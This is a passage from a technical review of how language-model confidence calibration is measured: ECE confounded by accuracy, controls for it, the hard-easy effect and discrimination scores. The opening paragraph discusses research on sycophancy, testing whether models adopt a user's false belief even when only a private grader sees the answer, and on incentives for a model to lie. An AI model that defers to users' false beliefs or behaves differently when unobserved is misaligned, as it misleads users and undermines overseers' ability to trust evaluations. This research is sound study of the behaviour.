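*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found evidence for this interpretation in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study added a user's false belief to factual questions and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions, although a model that was only trying to please the user should have gone back to its own answer in private. Models also followed false claims more often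 when the prompt described the source as more reliable. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

The private-grader result does not completely rule out lying, because a model that learned in training to agree with users might keep doing so when no user is watching. A stronger test would combine the repeated questions of Guo and colleagues with a private incentive like the one in KnownLieBench. Such an incentive gives the model a motive to deny a fact but no evidence against it. The facts would have to come from the model's memory, not from a document in the prompt, so that the model would be confident of some and unsure of others.

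## Calibration compared at equal accuracy

Testers can measure calibration without knowing what a model believes, because they need only its confidence in each answer and a record of which answers were right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites four studies in which larger models were better calibrated, and Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found the same tendency across twelve models. These results don't establish whether larger models are better at judging their own answers or simply get more of them right.

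### Identical confidence, different scores

If two models state 100% confidence in every answer, and one gets 90% right and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4. The first scores much better, although both assign confidence in the same way. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a case like this to argue that accuracy is a confounder, a third variable that can make calibration scores differ between models that assign confidence identically.

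If a model puts the same confidence q on every answer and gets a share a of them right, its ECE is |q − a|. As long as the model is overconfident, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers its ECE by one point. Ren and colleagues preferred a binned calibration error to the Brier score because the Brier score contains a second term that improves with accuracy. ECE has no such term, but it still depends on accuracy because it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

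The same thing can happen when confidence varies. Let m₁ be a model's average confidence when it is right and m₀ its average confidence when it is wrong. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then:

ECE = m₀ − a(1 − m₁ + m₀)

With m₁ = 0.95 and m₀ = 0.85, the ECE is 0.04 at 90% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%.

### Confidence that barely moves

Many real models resemble the two imaginary ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, and it hardly changed with size, but accuracy changed a great deal. On the science questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model got 33.7% right and had an ECE of 0.497, while the largest got 91.8% right and had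 an ECE of 0.023. Across all eleven models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE on these questions is −0.98, calculated from the published scores. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, and ran the same seven models on both versions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points. Across the seven models, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10, while average confidence stayed almost the same. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence had come from mistakes in the exam, so the drop in calibration error did not mean they had become better at judging their answers.

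Higher accuracy does not guarantee a lower ECE, because confidence can change too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were more accurate on MMLU than their base versions but worse calibrated.

### Three ways to hold accuracy equal

Yang and colleagues propose three controls. One keeps only the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. On those questions the two models necessarily have the same accuracy:

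shared accuracy = both right / (both right + both wrong)

If two models are both right on 55 of 100 questions and both wrong on 15, the tester drops the other 30 and calculates each model's ECE on the remaining 70, where both have an accuracy of 79%. In the study, this control kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, depending on the models and the dataset.

Another control keeps every question but reweights the answers of the more accurate model. If model A has accuracy a(A) and model B has a lower accuracy a(B), each of A's answers gets a weight:

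weight of a right answer = a(B) / a(A)

weight of a wrong answer = (1 − a(B)) / (1 − a(A))

With accuracies of 90% and 60%, the weights are 0.667 for A's right answers and 4 for its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from A, the 90 right ones now count as 60 and the 10 wrong ones as 40, so A's weighted accuracy is 60%. The two models that always state 100% now both have an ECE of 0.4.

The last control gives both models the same answers to judge. The tester pools A's answer and B's answer to each question and asks each model how likely each candidate is to be correct. The Brier score then becomes:

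candidate Brier score = average of (confidence in the candidate − correctness of the candidate)²

The average and the ECE both cover all candidates for all questions. Both models now grade the same mix of right and wrong answers. But grading answers is a different task from producing them, and a model with more knowledge will probably be better at it, so this control doesn't remove the effect of knowledge. The control can also expose a model that rates its own answers above better ones.

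### How often the rankings changed

Yang and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). They also compared Qwen3 models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and GPT-OSS models at high and low reasoning effort. They tested the models on five datasets. FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and parts of MMLU-Pro test reasoning.

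The researchers measured confidence in three ways:

- For stated confidence, they showed the model its answer and asked for a number from 0 to 100.
- For P(True), they asked whether the answer was true or false and took the probability the model gave to "true".
- For self-consistency, they ran the question ten times and counted how often the model's answer matched its first one.

Without any controls, the accuracy gap between two models correlated at −0.67 with their ECE gap, so a larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger lead in calibration. Each of the 40 data points is one pair of models on one dataset. The published 95% interval, −0.81 to −0.45, results from treating these points as independent. But they come from only eight pairs, some of which share a model, so the true uncertainty is larger.

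A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better score before the control has the worse score after it. Of all 720 comparisons, 265 (37%) were reversals. In comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending on the control, the score and the measure of confidence. In comparisons of thinking modes, it reached 65%. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points, but above that threshold they did not become steadily more common as the gap widened.

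The 65% applies to self-consistency when both models judge the same candidates. According to the published scores, it comes from the Brier score, which reverses in 13 of 20 comparisons. ECE reverses in only 6.

Some reversals are also too small to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much each gap varied. At least one of the three controls reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of 120 cases, but the intervals for the original gap and a reversed gap both excluded zero in only 31 of those.

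A reversal rate does not show which model gained, so the table gives the smaller model's ECE minus the larger model's, in percentage points, for stated confidence. A positive number means that the larger model is better calibrated.

| Pair and dataset | Accuracy (small, large) | No control | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, FreshQA | 21%, 39% | +11.0 | −1.5 | −1.6 | +7.2 |
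| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 41%, 72% | +12.2 | −0.6 | −7.2 | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5, GPQA | 33%, 50% | +13.6 | −2.5 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5, LiveBench | 17%, 37% | +16.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro | 49%, 72% | +21.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1, FreshQA | 32%, 49% | +17.9 | −3.9 | −4.7 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 60%, 79% | +11.0 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.1, GPQA | 19%, 40% | +18.2 | +8.2 | +13.3 | +14.1 |
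| Llama 3.1, LiveBench | 10%, 23% | +19.2 | +11.5 | +12.7 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro | 32%, 58% | +28.8 | +15.3 | +17.4 | +19.0 |

Without a control, the larger model leads in all ten rows. For Qwen2.5, the first two controls remove nearly all of that lead or put the smaller model ahead, usually by less than 3 points but by 7.2 on TriviaQA after reweighting. For Llama 3.1, the lead disappears on the two factual datasets but remains large on the three reasoning datasets. When both models judge the same candidates, the larger one leads in all ten rows, though usually by less than it does without a control.

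The published GPT-OSS scores cannot support a controlled comparison of model sizes. Each model's controlled scores are identical in the size comparison and in the comparison of high and low reasoning effort. These comparisons should use different questions and target accuracies, so the scores are not matched between the two sizes.

The two zeros for Qwen2.5 are doubtful too. Reweighting should not change the less accurate model's score, but the 7B model's score changed in both cases. With its original score, it would lead by 2.3 points on GPQA and 2.7 on LiveBench.

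These problems also affect the highest reversal rate for model size, which is 53% for reweighted ECE with stated confidence. Even with GPT-OSS included, the published gaps show five reversals and two ties in 15 comparisons, or at most 47% if both ties are counted as reversals. Two of the five reversals are GPT-OSS comparisons in which the reversal favored the larger model.

### Two perfectly calibrated models

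A control for accuracy should not penalize a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if Model A states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, and Model B states 60% and is right 60% of the time, both have an ECE of zero.

Reweighting A to B's accuracy makes A's 10 wrong answers out of 100 count as 40. A's confidence is still 90%, but its weighted accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 0.3. B's ECE stays at zero, so B appears far better calibrated. If the tester reweighted B to A's accuracy instead, B would have an ECE of 0.3 and A would have zero. The comparison favors whichever model supplies the target accuracy. The study's rule uses the lower accuracy as the target, so it favors the weaker model.

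Comparing only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong changes which model is better calibrated. Suppose that out of 100 questions, A and B are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, and only A is right on the other 30. Both models have 86% accuracy on the 70 questions with shared outcomes, but A's ECE on them is 0.04 and B's is 0.26.

| Comparison | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|
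| All answers, no control | 0 | 0 |
| A reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| B reweighted to 90% accuracy | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shared outcomes only | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Both controls fail here because they select or weight answers by whether they were right. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) described the same problem in weather and economic forecasting in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They compared an ideal forecaster with one who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the biased forecaster's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster looked better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. They advise grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For language models, that means taking all the answers given with 90% confidence and checking how many are right, as in ordinary calibration.

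Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give a general form of the counterexample. When the proportions of the outcomes change, a perfectly calibrated predictor usually stops being calibrated unless its probabilities change too. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If w₁ and w₀ are the weights on right and wrong answers, a confidence of c should become:

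w₁c / (w₁c + w₀(1 − c))

For A, this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, which would bring its ECE back to zero. Yang and colleagues' control changes the proportions but not the confidences.

Ordinary calibration measures whether A is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. The reweighted score measures how well calibrated A would be if it made as many mistakes as B but its right and wrong answers kept their present confidences. The two measures can disagree even in the case that motivated the control, where two models always state 100% confidence but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The more accurate model is better calibrated in the ordinary sense, since a doctor who trusts it completely will be misled one time in ten rather than four times in ten. The control shows only that this advantage comes from the model's higher accuracy.

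### The assumption behind reweighting

The counterexample violates an assumption stated in the appendices of *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, although the appendices do not discuss two well-calibrated models. Reweighting requires "conditional exchangeability", which means that confidence on right answers, and confidence on wrong answers, would each stay comparable if the model's accuracy changed. To meet this condition, A would have to keep stating 90% on a harder test where it was right only 60% of the time. A model that detected the harder questions would lower its confidence.

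The assumption is plausible for models like those in Shen's study, which state high confidence whether their accuracy is 30% or 90%. A tester could check the assumption for a particular model by giving that model harder questions until its accuracy fell to 60%, then recording its stated confidence.

Another appendix shows when the Brier ranking reverses for any given target accuracy, but gives no guidance on which target to choose. In the example of A and B, B has the lower ECE at every target below 75%, and A does at every target above it. Reporting the comparison at several targets would show this dependence.

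Yang and colleagues advise testers to read the three controls together and to treat disagreement as a sign that the conclusion depends on which control is used. That advice would help with A and B, since A scores better on the shared outcomes but B scores better after reweighting. But they also recommend reporting the reweighted score by default, and a tester who followed only that recommendation would mark A down for a fault it does not have.

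### Which claims about larger models survive

Larger models tend to have a lower ECE when they state their confidence. Controlling for accuracy cannot refute this description, because it concerns how far a user can take each model's confidence at face value. The tendency has exceptions, however, and depends on how testers measure confidence. Without controls, the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had the lower ECE in all ten comparisons with stated confidence, but in only seven with P(True) and five with self-consistency. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found no consistent relation between size and calibration among models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On one task, the 7B model's ECE was 18% lower than the 13B model's.

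There is much weaker evidence for the stronger claim that larger models are better at adjusting their confidence to their chances of being right. The Qwen2.5 results and the nearly constant confidences Shen reported suggest that much of larger models' usual calibration advantage comes from accuracy alone. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) likewise found that accuracy rose with size while discrimination stayed about the same.

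Some larger models, but not all, seem to adjust their confidence better. Llama 3.1 70B kept a lead of 8 to 17 points on the reasoning datasets under the first two controls. This is fairly strong evidence because reweighting tends to disadvantage the more accurate model. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, the 7B and 13B models stated about 99% confidence on average, while the 70B model was somewhat underconfident.

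Small models can be well calibrated. Shen used 200 questions to fit a simple correction to each model's stated confidence. For Gemma 3 1B on the science questions, the correction lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. It kept the answers in the same order of confidence and did not change any of them, so the model still got only 25.5% right, but its corrected confidence was close to that low accuracy.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that trivial corrections can look like the best available methods when calibration is reported without measures of predictive performance. They therefore recommend reporting both. A hospital choosing between models could use a sample of its own questions to correct each model's confidence before comparing them. This may remove much of the difference in ECE, but it will not remove the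 difference in accuracy.

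## Overconfidence and task difficulty

If a hospital uses a sample of its own questions to correct a model's confidence, the correction suits questions of similar difficulty. The model may still be too confident on harder questions and not confident enough on easier ones. Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Testing for it in language models requires comparing each model's results on hard and easy questions.

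Overconfidence here is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence. ECE alone cannot show the effect because it ignores the direction of the gap.

### Hard and easy question sets

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had 11 models answer questions from six sets and state how likely each answer was to be right. They registered their analysis plan in advance, although they compared the hard and easy sets only afterwards. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the gap differed greatly between sets. The table averages the published results for the 11 models on five of the sets:

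| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

HaluEval is weak evidence about difficulty. The researchers supplied the answers and made about half of them false, so the 52% is the share of true answers and would be the same for any model. The 17-point gap shows how readily models accept a supplied answer as true.

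The other four sets fit the hard-easy effect. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was overconfident on the two easiest sets. On LSAT-AR, four models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles and were slightly underconfident on average. The other seven solved 29% to 45%, averaging 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. All the overconfidence in the LSAT-AR average came from these seven models, for which the puzzles were very hard.

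These sets also differ in format, subject and number of answer options, any of which could affect confidence. OpenAI's o3 stated 83% confidence on BoolQ, where it got 86% of the questions right, but 76% on SAT-EN, where it got 98% right. Michael and colleagues therefore built the sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same.

### LifeEval

Each LifeEval question describes a person by sex and an age they have reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A smaller margin makes the question harder.

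The researchers calculated the true probability from United States life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age for people who reach it. For every age within the margin, they multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of then dying at it, and added up the results. Suppose that 40% of people who reach 100 die at that age, and that the figure is 50% at both 101 and 102. For someone who has reached 100, a guess of 101 with a margin of one year is right with probability:

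0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.85

A model's score is the average probability that its guesses are right. Nobody can reliably predict a stranger's age at death, so even the best possible guesses would score only 56.8%. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the probability of success rose by 82.

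Michael and colleagues also fitted a line for each model to measure how fast its overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it does not adjust at all.

| Model | Score | Average confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
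| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

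Ten of the eleven models were within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, so accuracy can explain little of the spread in their ECEs and slopes. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were equally accurate, but GPT-4o's overconfidence rose more than three times as fast with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's confidence was about 80% whether the margin was one year or twenty.

Models with steeper slopes also tended to have higher ECEs, with a correlation of about +0.88 across the eleven models. However, a model that always stated 53% and was right 53% of the time would have an ECE of zero despite a steep slope of about 1. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ECE than Llama 3.1 70B but a slightly steeper slope.

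Some of the models with shallow slopes may have remembered the life tables, which are public. Another model, acting as a judge, found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. Among answers with no sign of the tables, the slopes of these last three models were still 0.18, 0.60 and 0.99, so memory does not account for the differences between them.

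A model with a shallow slope on LifeEval may still adjust its confidence poorly on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did well on LifeEval, but on LSAT-AR it was 81% confident and 42% accurate. A model can judge how hard a LifeEval question is from the margin it states, whereas a logic puzzle gives no such cue. A better reasoner could also find the answer to a puzzle, while most of the uncertainty about a stranger's death is chance. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a newer test with exact probabilities, can make questions harder in two separate ways, by hiding useful facts or by adding randomness to the outcome.

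### Why overconfidence grows as accuracy falls

Michael and colleagues explain the effect by the weak and noisy link between confidence and accuracy, an account they trace to Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. Suppose a model's confidence moves only half as far as its accuracy:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
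| 90% | 85% | −5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 40% | 60% | +20 |

The model needs no wish to impress anyone for this to happen. Overconfidence grows because accuracy falls faster than confidence.

A perfectly calibrated model can show the same pattern if it cannot always tell hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a test has 200 easy questions, of which the model gets 90% right, and 200 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. The model recognises the difficulty of a question three times out of four. It states 80% confidence when a question looks easy and 60% when it looks hard:

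| Questions | Answers at 80% confidence | Answers at 60% confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 150 | 50 | 75% | 90% |
| 200 hard | 50 | 150 | 65% | 50% |

Of the 200 answers at 80% confidence, 135 + 25 = 160 are right, or 80%. Of the 200 at 60%, 45 + 75 = 120 are right, or 60%. The ECE over the whole test is therefore zero, even though the model is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. On the hard questions alone, the model's ECE would be 0.15. A model with a high ECE on a hard benchmark may therefore still be well calibrated on the mix of questions its users ask.

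This does not fully explain every model's calibration error on LifeEval. Each ECE covers all four margins together, so a model like the one in the example would have an ECE near zero. Claude Haiku 3's ECE was 0.267 because it was also far too confident on average.

The effect can also appear without any bias in judgement. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that plotting overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) against accuracy uses the same measured accuracy twice. Suppose a person has 75% confidence and a true accuracy of 75% on each of four topics, but luck makes the measured accuracy 80% on two topics and 70% on the other two. The person then appears 5 points underconfident on the "easy" topics and 5 points overconfident on the "hard" ones, so chance alone produces a perfect negative correlation between overconfidence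 and accuracy. Using half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence removes this problem.

The ends of the confidence scale also limit the direction of errors in stated confidence. An error can only lower the number when confidence should be 100%, and can only raise it when confidence should be 50% on a two-option question, where the scale starts at 50%.

In 17 samples of people's answers from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, it fell by only 0.20 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. LifeEval avoids the first problem because its probabilities come from a table rather than a sample of answers. The second problem, the ends of the scale, may add a little overconfidence when the true probability is around 10%, but cannot explain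 why a model would state about 80% at every margin.

Language models' confidence may vary with task difficulty even less than people's does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found this for three models that are now old, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Training can change how confidence responds to difficulty, but rewarding a model for accurate confidence may not be enough. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with such rewards was still overconfident by 23 points on one hard set of mathematics problems and by 52 on a set of trivia questions unlike its training material. Adding a round of training before the reward training reduced both its overconfidence on hard sets and its underconfidence on easy ones.

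### When tests differ in difficulty

Since overconfidence depends on difficulty, a model's average overconfidence depends on how many hard questions the tester includes. GPT-4o was 5 points underconfident on SciQ and 50 points overconfident on LSAT-AR. On a test with nine SciQ questions for every LSAT-AR question, its average confidence would be within a point of its accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would be 22 points overconfident.

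Differences in the mix of questions can also reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a smaller gap than GPT-4o on both sets, slightly on SciQ (4.8 points against 4.9) and clearly on LSAT-AR (39 against 50). But if Sonnet were tested on the evenly mixed test and GPT-4o on the easier one, Sonnet would be 17 points overconfident and GPT-4o's overall gap would be close to zero. This is a Simpson's reversal, and giving both models the same questions prevents it.

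A model may have a higher ECE in law than in medicine simply because the law questions were harder, and using the same questions for every model does not solve this problem. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), the average ECE of five models rose from 0.11 on school mathematics to 0.63 on a mathematics competition. These values are not comparable with those for stated confidence, because confidence was derived from the spread of the models' output probabilities.

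*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that when domains are pooled, those with easy questions can dominate the score and mask poor calibration in the hard ones. It recommends scoring each domain separately and then averaging the scores. Each domain then counts equally, however many questions it has, but the domains still differ in difficulty.

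Measured overconfidence also depends on how testers choose questions. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 samples of people's answers to two-option general knowledge questions. When researchers drew questions at random from a defined field, such as all the countries of the world, people were 73% confident and 72% accurate. When researchers chose questions in other ways, people were still 73% confident but only 64% accurate. Informal selection seems to favour surprising facts, which mislead people whose knowledge is usually reliable. Benchmarks that keep only the questions models get wrong probably exaggerate overconfidence for the same reason.

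The relation between model size and calibration can depend on task difficulty. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 after answering questions from 38 tasks. On standard tasks, the gap between rated confidence and accuracy narrowed as models got larger, but on hard tasks it remained wide even for the largest models.

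### Hard for people, hard for models

A tester needs a measure of difficulty to compare questions of equal difficulty. Many questions come with a human-based label, such as a school grade or an expert's rating. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared such labels with difficulty scores estimated from the answers of thousands of models. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at +0.49 for one set of math problems and at −0.08 for another.

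Some of these labels, such as the length of a question, are only rough guesses at what people find hard. People's own answers are a better measure, and *The Shared Word* (2026) used them for Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that people missed in all three attempts and 47% of those that people solved in all three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people missed in every attempt, so a tester who labelled those puzzles "hard" and expected this model to be overconfident on them would be wrong.

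*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies in which models mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable relation between how well human markers agreed when marking a question and how well models marked it.

### Models' own difficulty ratings

A tester could instead ask the model how hard a question is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate problems in microeconomics, each with one verified answer. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the pairs of model and problem into four groups by rating:

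| Difficulty rating | Correct answers | Pairs with no correct answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models could pick out many of the hardest problems, but they were about as likely to succeed on a problem they rated 6 as on one they rated 3. Accuracy tended to fall as rated difficulty rose, as it should, but the correlation was weak (−0.185 over all 2,157 pairs).

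That figure is a pooled correlation. Across the 38 models, the rank correlation between average rating and accuracy was only −0.07, so models that rated the exam harder were hardly less accurate. Akimitsu does not report a within-model correlation, but the formula for pooled correlations gives a rough estimate. If a fifth of the variance in both ratings and accuracy lay between models, the within-model correlation would be about −0.21. A model's ratings probably help a little in predicting which problems it will fail, and barely help in predicting how its accuracy compares with that of other models.

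Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found a possible reason. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. In one set of general knowledge questions, this shared impression of difficulty correlated at 0.59 with the questions' actual difficulty for the models. The correlation fell to 0.23 after excluding questions on which nearly all models gave the same prediction or nearly all had the same result. They suggest that models judge the difficulty of the remaining questions by surface features such as length and vocabulary.

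Akimitsu's main experiment added an irrelevant passage to problems, which made them harder without changing their solutions. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, so the models should have rated the problems as more difficult. Instead, their difficulty ratings fell by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, although a fall of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Despite the paper's title, the models did not rate their confidence in an answer, so the experiment does not show that the passage made them more confident.

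The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest-rated group compared with 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy cannot fall on a problem that a model never solves. When Akimitsu left out the model-problem pairs with no correct answers, the link between the difficulty rating and the drop in accuracy became weaker and only marginally significant.

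## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A doctor who uses a single model needs to know which of its answers to check, and even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two imaginary models. The first states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. The second is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. A doctor who checked every answer below 95% would catch all of the second model's mistakes.

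The second model has perfect discrimination and the first has none. Discrimination is a within-model relation, because it compares answers from the same model. Whether more accurate models discriminate better is a between-model question, and answering it requires a discrimination score for each model.

### Measuring discrimination

The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define it as a probability. In terms of confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it.

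The overconfident model from earlier sections got 45 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 24 of 40 at 60%. Its 69 right and 31 wrong answers form 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139 = 0.58.

How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends only on the order of the confidences. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100% when right and 99% when wrong, and so has terrible calibration but perfect discrimination. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out that recalibration that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged. Shen's correction keeps the order, so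 it improved the calibration of Gemma 3 1B but could not make the model's confidence better at picking out mistakes.

Cacioli uses another score, based on information theory:

information score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when its confidence is unknown, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. For the overconfident model, H is 0.893 bits. Once the confidence is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.811 bits for answers at 90% confidence and 0.971 bits for answers at 60%, which averages 0.875 bits over all answers. The reduction is 0.018 bits, so the information score is only 0.02. Cacioli's two imaginary models score 0 and 1.

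Psychologists often prefer the ratio meta-d′/d′, which Servajean and Servajean recommend for tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In that example, d′ measures how well the model tells positive sentences from negative ones, and meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The ratio is meant to correct for task performance. AUROC does not correct for it, and in their tests of three models on three tasks, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′.

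An open question such as "Who painted *Nighthawks*?" involves no two-way decision, so a tester who calculates the ratio has to get both numbers from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli explains that this keeps the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. The ratio can also be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran one model on the same 3,000 questions with its parameters stored in two number formats. The two formats' rankings of four domains by the ratio had a correlation of 0.00, while their rankings by AUROC were identical.

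### A perfect correlation that did not last

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly it picks its words), for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli calculated the confidence of each answer from the average log-probability the model gave to its words and word fragments, not from any confidence the model stated.

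Earlier versions of the study reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. The rank correlation on TriviaQA was −1.00. In July 2026, Cacioli published a corrected version after finding that the automatic grader had marked many right answers wrong. The table shows the TriviaQA results before and after the correction:

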